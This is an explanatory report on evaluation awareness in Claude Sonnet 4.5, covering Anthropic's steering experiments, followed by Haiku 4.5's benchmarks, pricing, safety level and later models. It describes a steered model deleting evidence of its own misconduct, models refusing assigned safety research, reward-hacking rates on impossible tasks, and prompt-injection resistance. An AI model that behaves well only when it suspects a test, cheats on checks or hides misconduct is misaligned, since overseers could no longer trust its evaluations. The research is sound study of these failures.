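Counting remarks can't reveal suspicions that a model doesn't write down. Anthropic therefore tried to suppress the suspicion inside the model to see whether its behaviour changed. The experiment used steering, which strengthens or weakens a chosen direction in a model's internal activity. That activity is a long list of numbers at each layer, and a direction in it can correspond to a concept.

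1. **Finding directions by comparing versions.** The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into separate features, on an early version and the final one. Several features that had grown stronger on the misalignment tests concerned fakery, including "fake or suspicious content" and "fictional content and entities". The researchers chose four such features and added six related ones.
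2. **Finding directions by contrast.** They recorded the activity for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activity for "The following is a real scenario". Four pairs of this kind gave four more directions.
3. **Setting the temptations.** They gave the model 100 staged scenarios in which it could gain by doing wrong. In one, it could delete evidence of its own misconduct during a maintenance window when nobody would log the deletion. Unsteered, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved.
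4. **Suppressing one direction at a time.** If *h* is the activity and *v* the direction, steering replaces *h* with *h* − *cv*, where *c* sets the strength. The researchers looked for a strength that had a clear effect without garbling the output.
5. **Counting misaligned actions.** Every direction reduced the remarks about testing. Misaligned actions rose to at most 8–9%, and most directions gave between 1% and 5% or none. Sonnet 4, unsteered, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.
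6. **Checking against random directions.** Ten random features, suppressed at the same strength as the chosen ones, reduced the remarks by less and produced no misaligned actions.

In the scenario with the maintenance window, the unsteered model refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed the contrast between testing and conversation, it deleted them. This suggests that unspoken awareness of being tested had contributed to the refusal.

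The effect was much weaker in other tests. On 50 prompts about sabotaging research, the unsteered model always mentioned a test and never misbehaved. Steering produced misaligned actions in only one or a few of the 50, whereas Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. On a set about financial crimes, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and none of the steering Anthropic tried led to a misaligned action.

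### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement over earlier models, but not all of it. The financial-crimes result supports a real improvement, since the model behaved well with little sign of suspicion and still behaved well under steering. Ordinary use also supports it, since Anthropic monitored about 10% of the model's actions in Claude Code during internal trials and found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models.

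The comparison with Sonnet 4 on the 100 temptations is weaker support. The difference between 8 or 9 cases and 11 could easily be due to chance. The comparison is also between a steered Sonnet 4.5 and an unsteered Sonnet 4, which might have done worse if Anthropic had suppressed its awareness. But 8–9% was the highest result from 14 steering directions, so it isn't the model's true rate of misbehaviour.

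The temptations also closely resembled scenarios that Anthropic had used in training. Sonnet 4.5 may have learned how to behave in that kind of test, in which case its perfect score would be a poor predictor of its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

Mowshowitz suggested that steering might disrupt the model, so that it occasionally misbehaves for no deeper reason. Anthropic had also considered this, because the steered model deleted the files without its usual reasoning. The results with random directions are evidence against such general disruption, but they don't rule out that the chosen directions also represented something related to ethics. Anthropic did point out that its contrasting prompts never mentioned good or bad behaviour.

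Evidence from a different method makes damage a less likely explanation. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, described experiments with OpenAI in which researchers edited a model's written reasoning but not its internal activity. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Most plausibly, then, Sonnet 4.5 did behave better than its predecessors and some of its good behaviour depended on recognising a test, though nobody has measured how much.

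Mowshowitz also objected that making a model less suspicious does not make it certain that nobody is checking. He proposed the reverse experiment of strengthening the model's awareness of being tested, or telling it outright that it was being evaluated. Anthropic's main answer was to call for more realistic tests. It added that the scenarios that made the model suspicious would have looked odd to a human too, and that a model which doubts an outlandish situation is safer than one that goes along with it. Mowshowitz agreed with the last point but doubted that more realistic tests would be enough for more capable models.

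### Awareness in later models

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic stopped training on staged temptations and removed other material that had encouraged talk of tests. Tim Hua, a researcher who had run similar steering experiments, wrote in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that the model still mentioned tests about as often as Sonnet 4.5. This time, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested had little effect on misaligned behaviour. Hua welcomed the change in training but thought Anthropic should have steered more than one layer and tried to eliminate the remarks about tests.

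Hobbhahn took the Opus 4.5 result as a sign that evaluation awareness arises from modern training in general. Apollo and OpenAI had removed examples of such awareness from the data for one training run, and it increased anyway. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested six openly available models. It compared successive versions of one family and found that awareness was present before fine-tuning, which then amplified it. It also found that what a model represents internally, what it writes and how it responds to steering can diverge, so a low count of remarks about being tested is poor evidence that a model is unaware.

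To make its tests more realistic, AISI took real tasks that staff had given to Claude Code and ran them in a simulated AI company, as described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* reports that Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 could not reliably tell these runs from the originals. When asked, they could still pick out the alignment tests because the tasks themselves were recognisable. None of the three sabotaged the safety research they were given, although Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused to do the research. AISI cautioned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

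In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported significantly more remarks about being tested than in earlier models, along with better results than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures. OpenAI has warned that such reasoning may not stay visible in what models write. Testers would then see fewer remarks even though the models were no less aware of being tested.

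## Claude Haiku 4.5 and the models that followed, October 2025 to December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model of the same generation, on 15 October 2025, sixteen days after Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* that the model coded about as well as Sonnet 4 at a third of the price and more than twice the speed. It cost $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. Willison pointed out that this was slightly more than Haiku 3.5 ($0.80 and $4) and much more than the first Haiku ($0.25 and $1.25), so only people switching from a Sonnet model saved money.

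Claude Haiku 4.5 was the first Haiku with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Anthropic trained it to track how much of its 200,000-token context window it had used, which made it less likely to stop a long task before finishing it.

### Its scores, and why Princeton's were lower

By Anthropic's own figures, Haiku 4.5 matched Sonnet 4 at fixing bugs and beat it at using a computer. Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on SWE-bench Verified, the test of 500 real bug reports. Sonnet 4 had scored 72.7%, a difference of three bugs, and Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2%. VentureBeat reported that Haiku 4.5 scored 50.7% on OSWorld's desktop tasks, about midway between Sonnet 4 (42.2%) and Sonnet 4.5 (61.4%). On Terminal-Bench, where a model has to finish jobs from a command line, Haiku 4.5 scored 41.0% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.0%.

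TechBriefly (2025) gives the test settings. For SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic gave the model a shell and a file editor, allowed 128,000 tokens of thinking and averaged the scores from 50 trials. It ran Terminal-Bench 11 times in the Terminus-2 harness, and OSWorld four times with a limit of 100 steps. Averaging makes a score steadier without raising it. The thinking allowance is generous, though, and using all of it once would cost 64 cents.

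The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by researchers at Princeton University, has much lower scores. HAL uses *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a subset of 50 bugs. *Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025)* reports that the model fixed 24% of them (12 bugs) for $147.89 in the default setting. *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* reports 44% (22 bugs) for $65.31 in the high reasoning setting. That is $12.32 per fixed bug in the first run and $2.97 in the second. The model probably took fewer wrong turns when it reasoned more, and wrong turns are expensive because the harness resends the whole conversation each time. HAL's costs leave out caching discounts, so a real bill would be lower.

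With 50 bugs, the 44% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so chance can't explain the gap from 73.3%. The harness is the more likely cause. Vals AI, a company that tests models, says SWE-bench evaluates the harness and the model together, and it gives every model only a shell to make the comparison fair. HAL used the same generalist agent that it uses for the general research questions of the GAIA benchmark, whereas Anthropic's harness had only the two tools needed to fix a bug.

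Sonnet 4.5 also scored lower outside Anthropic. Epoch AI uses a simple loop with a shell and editing tools, and reminds the model after each turn how many tokens it has left. Its page for Sonnet 4.5 lists a score of 71% on SWE-bench Verified, two points below Opus 4.1. A developer who puts either model into an existing harness shouldn't expect to match Anthropic's figure.

### When a team of Haikus saves money

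A session with one million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens costs $4.50 with Sonnet 4.5 ($3.00 for the input and $1.50 for the output). The same session costs $1.50 with Haiku 4.5. Anthropic suggested using the two together, with Sonnet 4.5 breaking a problem into parts and several Haiku 4.5 subagents working on them in parallel.

Suppose a job has five parts, each the size of that session. Sonnet 4.5 would do all five for $22.50. Haiku 4.5 would do them for $7.50, but Sonnet 4.5 might need one extra session, at $4.50, to plan the work and check the results. Each part that Haiku 4.5 fails would cost another $4.50 for Sonnet 4.5 to redo.

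| Parts that Haiku 4.5 fails | Cost of the team | Cost of Sonnet 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $22.50 |
| 1 | $16.50 | $22.50 |
| 2 | $21.00 | $22.50 |
| 3 | $25.50 | $22.50 |

The third failure cancels the saving. A job that can't be divided is a bad candidate from the start, because planning plus one Haiku session costs $6.00.

How many parts fail depends mostly on their size, so the planner has to cut the work into small pieces. Anthropic reported that Haiku 4.5 fixed 36.6% of the 45 SWE-bench bugs that would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with 45.3% for Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, Haiku would fail at about three parts in five. If it did equally well on those bugs in the headline trials, it fixed about 77% of the other 455. At that higher rate, it would fail at roughly one part in five, and the saving would be about $6.

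The example overstates how well Sonnet 4.5 would do, since it would also fail at about half of the hard parts. It also overstates how well the team would do, because it assumes that Sonnet 4.5 notices every failure. If a subagent returns a confident wrong answer and nobody checks it, correcting the cheap session's work can cost far more than $4.50. Several Haikus may also each have to read files that a single agent would read once.

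### Why Anthropic chose ASL-2

Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2, with lighter safeguards than Sonnet 4.5, after running tests meant to rule out the need for ASL-3.

Anthropic used only automated tests, with no expert red-teaming or trials of how much the model helped people. It mainly compared the results with those of Sonnet 4, which it had released under ASL-2 in May. Haiku 4.5 scored clearly lower on three of the five biological evaluations. On a fourth, a long virology task, it scored higher (0.76 against 0.60), but on a second task of that kind it scored 0.17 against 0.58, and Anthropic inferred that the model's skill was not robust. Anthropic learned little from the fifth evaluation because Sonnet 4 had already scored close to the maximum on most of it.

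Outside biology, Haiku 4.5 scored well below 50% on the long bug fixes, the level Anthropic had set as a checkpoint for autonomy. It solved 15 of 32 hacking challenges, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested several versions, including some trained to be helpful without refusing, and reported the most capable one, which makes the low scores more convincing. But the case still depends on Anthropic having been right about Sonnet 4.

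### Misalignment and the withheld results

In its launch post, Anthropic called Haiku 4.5 its safest model yet by one measure, the automated audit. It said the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was lower than Sonnet 4.5's by a statistically significant margin. In the system card, however, Anthropic called the score "slightly better" and said it was not confident enough in such fine comparisons to claim an improvement over Sonnet 4.5.

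The reason was evaluation awareness. Haiku 4.5 showed clear signs of suspecting a test in 9% of the 830 transcripts. When Anthropic ran both Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 through the same version of the audit, Haiku 4.5 had the somewhat higher rate. The 13% Anthropic had reported for Sonnet 4.5 came from an earlier version. Anthropic did not repeat the steering experiment on Haiku 4.5, and relied partly on the results for Sonnet 4.5, a similar but different model.

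Anthropic withheld the full results of its tests on blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 often wrote that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised tests when it didn't mention them. Anthropic ran the tests because a bad result would still have been alarming. It reported that the model behaved almost perfectly, with a handful of failures that may have been misunderstandings.

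Haiku 4.5 also provides a clue about where this recognition comes from. Its public training data ended in February 2025, three months before Anthropic introduced the blackmail scenario, so that data could not have included published reports of it. But Anthropic also trained the model on internally generated material, which might have contained something similar.

On average, Haiku 4.5 reward hacked about as often as Sonnet 4.5, but the rates differed by type of task. On coding problems on which earlier models were prone to cheat, Haiku 4.5 cheated 6% of the time, compared with 1% for Sonnet 4.5. On impossible tasks it cheated less often than Sonnet 4.5, 30% against 53%. Telling the models not to cheat lowered Haiku 4.5's rate only from 30% to 23%, while Sonnet 4.5's fell from 53% to 20% and Haiku 3.5's from 33% to 5%. People who delegate work to Haiku 4.5 therefore can't rely on that instruction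 alone and need to test the results.

Without Anthropic's classifiers, Haiku 4.5 resisted 72.2% of attempts to hijack it through instructions hidden on a screen in the computer-use test, compared with 78.0% for Sonnet 4.5. With the classifiers on, Haiku 4.5 resisted 92.4% and Sonnet 4.5 resisted 82.6%. Anthropic credited the classifiers, so Haiku 4.5's higher score is better evidence of how well they work than of the model's own resistance.

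### A common scale

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one number. For each model it estimates a capability *C*, and for each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

so a model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. Epoch AI fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150.

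Sonnet 4.5 scores 148 and ranked second of 142 models at its release. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* lists Haiku 4.5 at 143, sixteenth of 144 at release. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, the two Claude models of May 2025, score within a point of Haiku 4.5. This supports Anthropic's claim about Sonnet 4 better than the SWE-bench score does, because the index covers more than coding and an outside group produces it.

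The same gap on the index can correspond to different percentage-point gains on a benchmark. Sonnet 4.5 is five points above Haiku 4.5, and its successor Sonnet 4.6 is five points above Sonnet 4.5. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku 4.5 scores 71%, Sonnet 4.5 scores 82%, and Sonnet 4.6, with less room to improve, scores 87%. The gap between two models can also vary by subject. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks for short facts, Haiku 4.5 scores 13% and Sonnet 4.5 scores 31%, a much wider gap than in bug fixing. Ratios between index scores aren't meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

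### The successors

**Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)** took the coding lead from Sonnet 4.5 within two months. TechInformed reported that Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic cut the price of its large model by two thirds, to $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5's coding score with 76% fewer output tokens. In the example session, output would then cost $0.60 instead of $1.50 with Sonnet 4.5, but the million input tokens would cost $5 instead of $3.

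**Claude Sonnet 4.6 (February 2026)** was priced the same as Sonnet 4.5 and had a context window of a million tokens in beta. VentureBeat reported scores of 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified and 72.5% on OSWorld. The OSWorld score was about the level of the human testers and 11 points above Sonnet 4.5's. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6* reported that early users of Claude Code preferred it to Sonnet 4.5 about 70% of the time. They found that it read existing code more carefully before changing it and made fewer false claims of success. Epoch AI scores it at 153 on the ECI, which placed it fourth of 160 models at release.

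**Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026)** was the first of these Sonnets to cost less per token. Anthropic introduced it at $2 and $10 per million tokens and made that price permanent in August, which lowered the cost of the example session to $3.00. The Decoder (2026) reported that it scored 63.2% on SWE-bench Pro, up from 58.1% for Sonnet 4.6, but questioned whether it was a better deal if it used more tokens. With 50% more tokens, the session would cost $4.50, the same as with Sonnet 4.5. On OSWorld, Anthropic's charts showed better results than Sonnet 4.6 at the same cost.

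**Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026)**, released a little over thirteen months after Sonnet 4.5, scores 174 on the ECI, 26 points higher. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is smaller, at 20 points. Sonnet 4.5, once second, now ranks 77th of 241 models, and Haiku 4.5 ranks 109th of 240. Anthropic now proposes Fable or Opus as the planner for coding teams, the role it gave Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

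### What is still available

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the company announced Sonnet 4.5's retirement on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it from its own platforms on 30 November. Requests there now fail, and the recommended replacement is Sonnet 5.5, the September successor to Sonnet 5. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service set their own retirement dates. Opus 4.1 is also retired, so outsiders can no longer use Anthropic's API to compare the two models in the old and new versions of Claude Code. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models and hopes to make them public again someday.

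Anthropic promised not to retire Haiku 4.5 before 15 October 2026. That date has passed, but the model is still active. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model and had given none for Haiku 4.5 by early December.

Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, its current small model, on 7 October 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* lists a price of $0.10 and $0.50 per million tokens for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, and five times as much for longer ones. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, found that the same text takes about 1.25 times as many tokens as with Haiku 4.5. Allowing for that, the $1.50 session would cost about 19 cents if every prompt stayed under the limit, and 94 cents if every prompt exceeded it. An agent therefore loses most of the saving once its context exceeds 100,000 tokens.
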